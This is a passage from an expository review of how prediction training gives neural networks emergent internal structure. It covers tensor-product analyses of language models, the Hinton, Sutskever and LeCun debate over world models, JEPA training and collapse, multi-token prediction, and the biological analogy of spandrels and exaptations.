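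The method, DISCOVER, begins with a guess about the roles. The researchers adjust the vectors f and r, the matrix W and b until the formula reproduces a network's activations as closely as possible. They then replace those activations with the formula's vectors and run the rest of the network. If the network still answers correctly, the formula has captured the information the network needs.

The researchers started with 120 small networks of four types, trained to copy, reverse or interleave short lists of letters, with ten random starts for each combination of task and network type. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the formula worked in at least 97% of cases on average for every combination. Treating the list as an unordered set failed on these tasks, but it was enough for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order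 doesn't matter. The networks' structure therefore matched what the task required, and it reappeared from new random starts.

The researchers then studied seven large language models, including GPT-2 XL and Pythia-12B, which were trained only on prediction. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the model's activations at the full stop. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the formula's vectors worked perfectly when the roles were subject, verb and object. For more complicated sentences, grammatical roles worked much worse than positions in the sentence.

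The formula's vectors worked better than the real ones for these complicated sentences when positions were used as roles. The separate network reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real activations in GPT-OSS-20b's middle layer and 96% from the formula's vectors. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that language models approximate a symbolic structure that the formula implements exactly. The formula also has an advantage, because it is given the correct words and positions and can't lose any of them.

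To test whether a language model itself uses this structure, they replaced GPT-OSS's own activations for the changeable part of each prompt, at every layer, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. With roles specific to each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original.

The researchers could also edit part of a representation by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 changed the answer from −14 to −34. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject made the model respond as if the economists, rather than the tourists, had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 0.903. The researchers had fitted the formula to the activations rather than training it to change answers, so a false match like the parasite features in Llama is less likely.

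Engineers gave GPT-OSS position information only through its attention queries and keys, not through a signal in the residual stream, so the model has to build any role vectors itself. The formula also predicted representations for many pairings that the researchers had withheld when fitting it, such as a familiar word in a new position. Its predictions were well above chance for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

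McCoy and colleagues leave open how training produces this structure. They note that the structure may depend on text written by people, who already use symbols in an organised way. The formula also covers a broad family of schemes for combining symbols, so its success doesn't show which one a network uses.

### What the finished models leave open

In Othello, researchers can compare a probe's output with the real board, but they have no equivalent way to check the contents of Claude's J-space. Gurnee and colleagues can't make sense of some readouts, and can't tell whether these are noise or real content they fail to recognise.

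The choice of vocabulary also limits what researchers can find. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found that one meaning "what does this mean" appears at ambiguous sentences. Nanda suspects that English-language models hold something similar, but a lens restricted to single tokens couldn't show it. McCoy and colleagues face a related problem because they have to supply the roles, which is manageable for sentences built from templates but much harder for ordinary text.

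Both studies also began with an analogy. Gurnee and colleagues tested for properties that global workspace theory led them to expect, and Nanda's simpler idea of a working memory fits many of the same results. Starting from a theory is useful because its predictions can fail, as they partly did for number words. But the theory may have influenced which experiments the researchers ran and what they called the results.

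Neither study retrained a large language model from a new random start. The J-space appeared in several Claude models and, less clearly, in Qwen, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. But all these models are transformers trained on large amounts of human text, which makes it hard to separate the effects of learning to predict from the effects of the architecture. McCoy and colleagues examined seven language models, but only GPT-OSS in depth, because that analysis alone took more than 3,000 hours of GPU time.

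Computing requirements are less of an obstacle for the lens. A lens built from ten passages works almost as well as one built from 1,000, and Nanda's team built one for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs. Researchers could therefore apply the lens to copies of an open model saved during training, or to small models trained from different starts. Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know when in prediction training the J-space appears, or how it depends on a model's size. They predict that if the workspace takes its verbal form from the model's output, models that also generate images could develop a visual part.

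## The dispute over whether such structure should be left to emerge

Prediction training gives networks organised representations that nobody specified, and networks use at least some of them. Researchers disagree about how far to rely on training to produce this structure. Some expect better prediction to lead to better models of the world, while others want engineers to choose more of the structure by changing the architecture or the loss.

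### Predicting well enough

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the case for emergence in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (October 2023). He argued that a model has to understand sentences to predict the next word very accurately. He illustrated this with a riddle for GPT-4. The rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones. A model will predict such answers better if it can work out what happens to the paint.

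According to R&D World, Hinton introduced a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and he still considers language models the best account of how people understand language. The blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023) describes its author as also doing "glorified autocomplete" for much of a typical research meeting. If so, fluent and useful talk may often need less understanding than Hinton assumes.

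Ilya Sutskever made a more ambitious version of the argument in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that compressing the statistics of text requires a model to understand what produced them. They were produced by people, who have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor could deduce those as well. He thought such a model might even estimate what an exceptionally wise person would do, although no such person had written any of its training text.

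The argument depends on what "good enough" means. The theory of optimal prediction supports it only for an optimal predictor, and only for hidden causes that affect later tokens. Methods that need less computation can predict almost as well, as in the networks that continued planetary orbits without computing gravity. Quanta Magazine calls such methods "bags of heuristics" and describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed, though with a consistent street map it could have found other routes.

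Hinton and Sutskever could reply that this model didn't yet predict well enough. That is a fair defence of the principle, but no real network reaches the lowest possible loss, so we can conclude little from the principle about any particular network.

Sutskever has since become more critical of current training. In Patel's second interview with him, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but hardly for mathematics or programming, so Sutskever suspects that people have a better way of learning. This is compatible with his 2023 argument about what accurate prediction requires, but it suggests that training on ever more text may be a poor way to achieve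 it.

### LeCun's objection to predicting words

Yann LeCun agrees that a network can probably learn a world model by prediction, but he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024) that it "most probably" could not do so by predicting words. He therefore disagrees with Hinton and Sutskever largely about what a network should predict.

LeCun also means something stricter by "world model". In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines it as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. One can use such a system to compare actions before choosing one. LeCun told the audience that language systems are "completely helpless" in the physical world. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said much the same about how they handle data from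 video and industrial sensors.

One of LeCun's arguments concerns the amount of data. In 2024 he estimated that a large language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 20 megabytes per second, has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerve, fifty times as much. In *AI for the Real World* (2026), by Gamble, an investor in LeCun's company AMI Labs, LeCun uses a much lower rate for the optic nerve. This reduces the child's total to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which he now says is roughly the size of the training text.

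By LeCun's own figures, the advantage of vision has shrunk from fifty-fold to almost nothing. Bytes are also a poor measure because, as Lex Fridman objected, language is already highly compressed, and LeCun himself believes that a good representation discards most visual detail. LeCun's stronger argument is that people rarely write down what everyone knows from handling objects, so more text of the same kind won't supply it.

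LeCun makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where he thinks much of the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. A program's text determines what the program does, much as the moves in Othello determine the board, but a description of a kitchen omits most of the physical details.

His claim in 2024 that language models produce one word after another without planning the answer was too sweeping. Hanna and Ameisen later found that a model selected "accountant" before writing "an", and Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude's answers by swapping an unstated intermediate concept. These findings show some planning and reasoning in text, but not that the same models could predict the effects of a robot's movement.

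### Abilities acquired indirectly

Nolfi, writing in August 2023, accepts that language models have real cognitive abilities and asks how they acquired them. He compares the process to evolution, which produced walking and flying although it selected only for reproduction. Suppose the hero of a story takes a key from an open chest that contained nothing else. The story can't sensibly continue with the hero taking an apple out of the chest. A model that keeps track of the chest's contents will predict the text better, even though nobody trains it to do so.

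Nolfi gives several reasons why such an indirect process works. A huge amount of text is available, and written language is more predictable than, say, a robot's contact with its surroundings, where tiny differences can soon have large effects. The prediction error is also a very informative measure of a model's skills, and Nolfi holds that any improvement in a skill lowers it.

But an improvement in prediction can be too small to matter much in training. Suppose a skill raises the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 1, but only for one token in a million. It lowers the average loss by ln 2 divided by a million, or about 0.0000007, so gradient descent may never produce it.

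Nolfi also expects these models' abilities to stay within the human range, because people wrote the text they are trained on. A model could still outperform any individual by combining many people's skills. He contrasts these models with AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies unknown to people.

The earlier example of a text that gives a number's prime factors is a reason to doubt this limit, because a model that predicts the factors has to do something the writer never did and perhaps couldn't do. Predicting a text can therefore require abilities its author lacks, whether or not training ever produces them.

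### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative grew out of about ten years of failed attempts to train networks to predict the next frames of a video. A language model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability, but a video has far too many possible continuations for that. Even a 10-by-10 image in which each pixel is either black or white has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

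One of LeCun's examples is a pen balanced on end. When you let go, you know it will fall but not in which direction. Suppose only two pixels matter, one on each side, and the pen ends up at (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. A network that minimises the squared error will predict (0.5, 0.5), a grey pen on both sides. That outcome never happens, and the squared error is 0.5 whichever way the pen falls.

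The sum of the two pixels is 0 while the pen stands and 1 once it has fallen, whichever way it goes. A network can predict this sum perfectly because the sum doesn't depend on the direction of the fall.

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, learns such a summary instead of relying on an engineer to choose it. An encoder E converts both the visible part of a video, x, and the missing or later part, y, into representations. A predictor P then tries to get from the first to the second:

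loss = |P(E(x)) − E(y)|²

Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor together. Unpredictable details raise the loss, so it pays for the encoder to leave them out.

E can leave out too much. If it produces the same numbers for every video, P can always predict them and the loss is zero. Researchers call this *collapse*. LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, describes preventing collapse as the main difficulty of the method.

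Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't have this problem, because its targets are tokens that the network can't change. Hong shows that a language model with a constant internal state could do no better than predict how common each token is overall.

### Preventing collapse

Contrastive learning, one of the older remedies, adds pairs that don't belong together, such as the start of the pen video and the end of a video about a dog. Training moves the prediction toward the right ending and away from the wrong one, which is impossible if the encoder gives every input the same representation. LeCun describes this in terms of energy, a score that should be low for combinations that occur in the data and high for others.

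Another remedy penalises representations that don't vary. For instance, one can add the term

|C − I|²

where C is the table of variances and covariances of the numbers in the representation, I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the bars mean adding up the squared entries. With a representation of two numbers, a constant encoder gets a penalty of 2. An encoder whose two numbers both have variance 1 but are copies of each other also gets 2. The penalty is zero only if each number has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated, so it discourages partial collapse as well.

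A third method, *stop-gradient*, treats E(y) as fixed when computing the slopes. Each step then moves the prediction towards the target without moving the target towards the prediction. The constant solution still has a loss of zero, but training is less likely to reach it. V-JEPA, a version for video, combines this with targets produced by a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

None of these methods guarantees a useful representation. If every video carried its own fixed watermark, an encoder could avoid collapse by representing only the watermark, which would vary between videos and be perfectly predictable within each one. That encoder would learn nothing about falling pens.

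### Intuitive physics

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) provides the best-known evidence for the approach. It uses a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that violate their expectations. In a typical test, a video shows a ball rolling behind a screen and either coming out on the other side or vanishing. Researchers measure how far a model's predictions are from what happens next. A model that has learned some physics should have larger errors when the ball vanishes.

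V-JEPA consistently distinguished possible videos from impossible ones without being trained for the test. Comparable models that predict pixels performed at around chance, as did multimodal language models, which accept images or video as well as text. V-JEPA's performance varied with the training data, the model's size, and which parts of a video it had to predict from which others. But every version did significantly better than chance, including one with 115 million parameters and one trained on a single week of unique video.

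This is good evidence that predicting representations can teach a network some regularities of the physical world. The comparison with pixel prediction is harder to interpret because pixel errors include unpredictable texture and noise, which may hide a small difference between a possible and an impossible event. A pixel model could therefore have learned more about physics than its score reflects. The multimodal models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may perform differently.

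V-JEPA in this test also falls short of LeCun's own definition of a world model, because it predicts what will happen without taking an action as input. Other companies have continued to build models that generate pixels. Gamble notes that Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates, frame by frame, worlds that users can explore in real time. Such models can generate video, but whether doing so produces representations as useful as a JEPA's remains in dispute.

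### Predicting several tokens and future states

Language models can also be trained to predict several future tokens at each position, which is called multi-token prediction. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how this training affects a model's internal map. They trained transformers to find routes through networks of 100 places, then compared the representations of different routes that led to the same next place and had the same goal. A transformer with a consistent map should represent such routes similarly.

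The results for randomly connected places were:

| Training target | Similarity of matching routes | Probability of a tested illegal shortcut | Total probability of legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.29 | 0.000027 | 0.995 |
| Next four tokens | 0.44 | 0.000104 | 0.985 |
| Next four tokens, with future states | 0.46 | 0.000063 | 0.990 |

Looking four tokens ahead made the matching routes more alike, but it also made illegal moves more likely. Zhong and colleagues explain this with two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. In a simple linear model, the score for reaching E from A in two steps is

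w(A→C) · w(C→E) + w(A→D) · w(D→E)

The model learns from the second route that D leads to E, so w(D→E) is positive. Raising w(A→D) then raises the score for E, even though no route in the data goes from A to D. This is possible because the two-step target specifies the destination but not a legal way to reach it.

Their remedy resembles a JEPA. The network must also predict the hidden state it will have after reading the true tokens that come next, and its predicted states must lie close to the vectors of the upcoming tokens. A constant hidden state would satisfy the first requirement, but it couldn't predict the tokens. The additional targets undid about half of the increase in illegal shortcuts.

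Zhong and colleagues then used taxi routes through Manhattan. The share of valid routes rose from 99.3% with next-token prediction to 99.8% with the best new version. When they forced the network to make a random legal turn at 1% of steps, the share of routes that still reached the goal rose from 69.2% to 73.3%. A 40-step route has a 67% chance of having no forced turns, so many of the routes that reached the goal may have had none.

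The network's map also remained far from consistent. One score measures how often the network rates a continuation it generated after one route as plausible after another route to the same place with the same goal. That score rose from 0.108 to 0.143, where a true map would score 1. Precision in telling different situations apart fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

A planner needs more than a good prediction of the next state, because it has to feed each predicted state back in to get the one after. Hong gives an example in which each state keeps 90% of the previous one and adds random noise. The best possible predictor has an average squared error of 1 after one step and about 4.3 after eight. If each state keeps all of the previous one, the error after eight steps is 8. Even if a language model predicts every next token as well as possible, a part of its hidden state that doesn't affect the next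 token can drift in this way.

### What engineers still leave to learning

Engineers require a JEPA's representations to be predictable and to vary, but they don't specify that it should represent objects or the fact that objects continue to exist behind screens. Zhong and colleagues likewise made future states a target without specifying what those states should contain. Such methods change which features are required or favoured, but the content still comes from the data.

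Earlier researchers did build in the content. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, had a handmade model of blocks on a table and could answer whether a pyramid can support a block. According to Quanta Magazine, such models failed in more realistic settings. By the late 1980s Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, had rejected explicit world models altogether.

Today's dispute is therefore mostly about how much engineers should specify when they set up the learning. When a CBS News interviewer suggested that people had designed these systems, Hinton answered that they had designed only the learning algorithm, and he compared this to designing "the principle of evolution". Hinton's description also fits LeCun's alternative.

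### Spandrels, exaptations and functions

Biologists have argued about a similar question. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues explained nearly every trait as an *adaptation*, something natural selection built because it helped organisms survive or reproduce.

Their counterexample came from St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where domes rest on rounded arches. Two arches that meet at a right angle leave a tapering triangular space between them. Anyone who puts a dome on such arches gets these spaces, though the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had made them for the mosaics. In biology, a *spandrel*, named after these spaces, is a trait that arose as a by-product of other traits.

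In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term *exaptation* for a trait with a current use that selection did not shape it for. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before birds used them to fly. A spandrel becomes an exaptation if organisms later put it to use.

Many philosophers define a trait's function by its history. On the *selected-effects* view, which Ruth Millikan and others developed, a function is an effect that explains why the trait is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Robert Cummins's 1975 alternative defines a part's function as what it contributes to some ability of the whole system, whatever the part's history.

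The two accounts require different experiments on networks. Removing or replacing a feature tests what it contributes now, which is its function in Cummins's sense. To find a selected function, researchers have to study training, as Rofin and colleagues did when they split the gradient into three routes.

In a network trained on Othello moves, a feature representing a disc's colour resembles an adaptation if training builds it at a given position in the move sequence because it helps predict the next move, or only later ones. If the network doesn't use the feature at that position for any prediction, and computes it there only because it applies the same weights everywhere, the feature is a spandrel.

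Networks have exaptations too. Claude's base model had already learned to represent words of sympathy, presumably because this helps to predict what people write. Post-training then used these representations in an assistant. Training can also make use of random weights, as in the transformers that learned algorithms when only their embeddings were trained.

### Where the comparison with evolution fails

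Natural selection works on a population whose members differ partly at random. Gradient descent changes a single network and calculates which way to move each weight, without competition between networks. Someone who thinks functions require competition could therefore deny that a network's features have selected functions. But the underlying idea, that a thing is there because of what it does, still applies, since gradient descent moves a weight in a particular direction because that direction lowers the loss.

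By-products may also arise differently in evolution and in training. Selection acts on whole organisms, so a useless gene can spread because it lies next to a useful one. Gradient descent computes a separate slope for every weight, so a useless feature is more likely to come from a weight that is useful for something else than from one that just has useful neighbours.

Unlike evolution, engineers choose their objective and data for a purpose, so a feature can have one function that training selected it for and another that the engineers intended. Training produced the sentiment neuron because the neuron helped predict text, but OpenAI's researchers wanted a representation that could classify reviews.

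### Does "incidental" mean unreliable?

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* that such structure should not be left to emerge. Nothing in the training objective forces a language model's internal structure to be causally consistent, so they expect any resemblance to a world model to be fragile. As evidence, they wrote the rules of a new game in ordinary language and turned them into a simulator. Agents trained in the simulator won about 79% of games, compared with 11% for language models that worked from text. But the agents had practised this particular game with exact information about its state, so the result shows the value of those advantages and is weak evidence about whether unplanned structure is fragile.

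Spandrels appear whenever a dome is set on arches, and a by-product of shared weights should likewise reappear in every training run. But it may not be accurate, because no prediction gets worse when it is wrong. Consistent with this, probes in Othello recovered useless squares less well than useful ones. Yet even a selected feature can be relied on only in the kinds of situation that training covered. Training had selected for the Manhattan network's ability to find routes, but the network still failed when streets were blocked.

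A by-product can also become important if another part of the network comes to depend on it, and removing it will then do as much damage as removing an adaptation. Some features that people call incidental are unintended but are not by-products. For instance, a model's association of professors with men helped it predict the training text.

A feature that nobody designed can still be predictable. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from a table of word counts. Abilities are harder to forecast. Nolfi points out that the overall loss falls predictably as models grow, whereas particular abilities may seem to appear suddenly. Part of this suddenness can come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all are right. If the accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from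 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. Researchers who had measured the accuracy on single tokens in smaller models could have predicted the jump.
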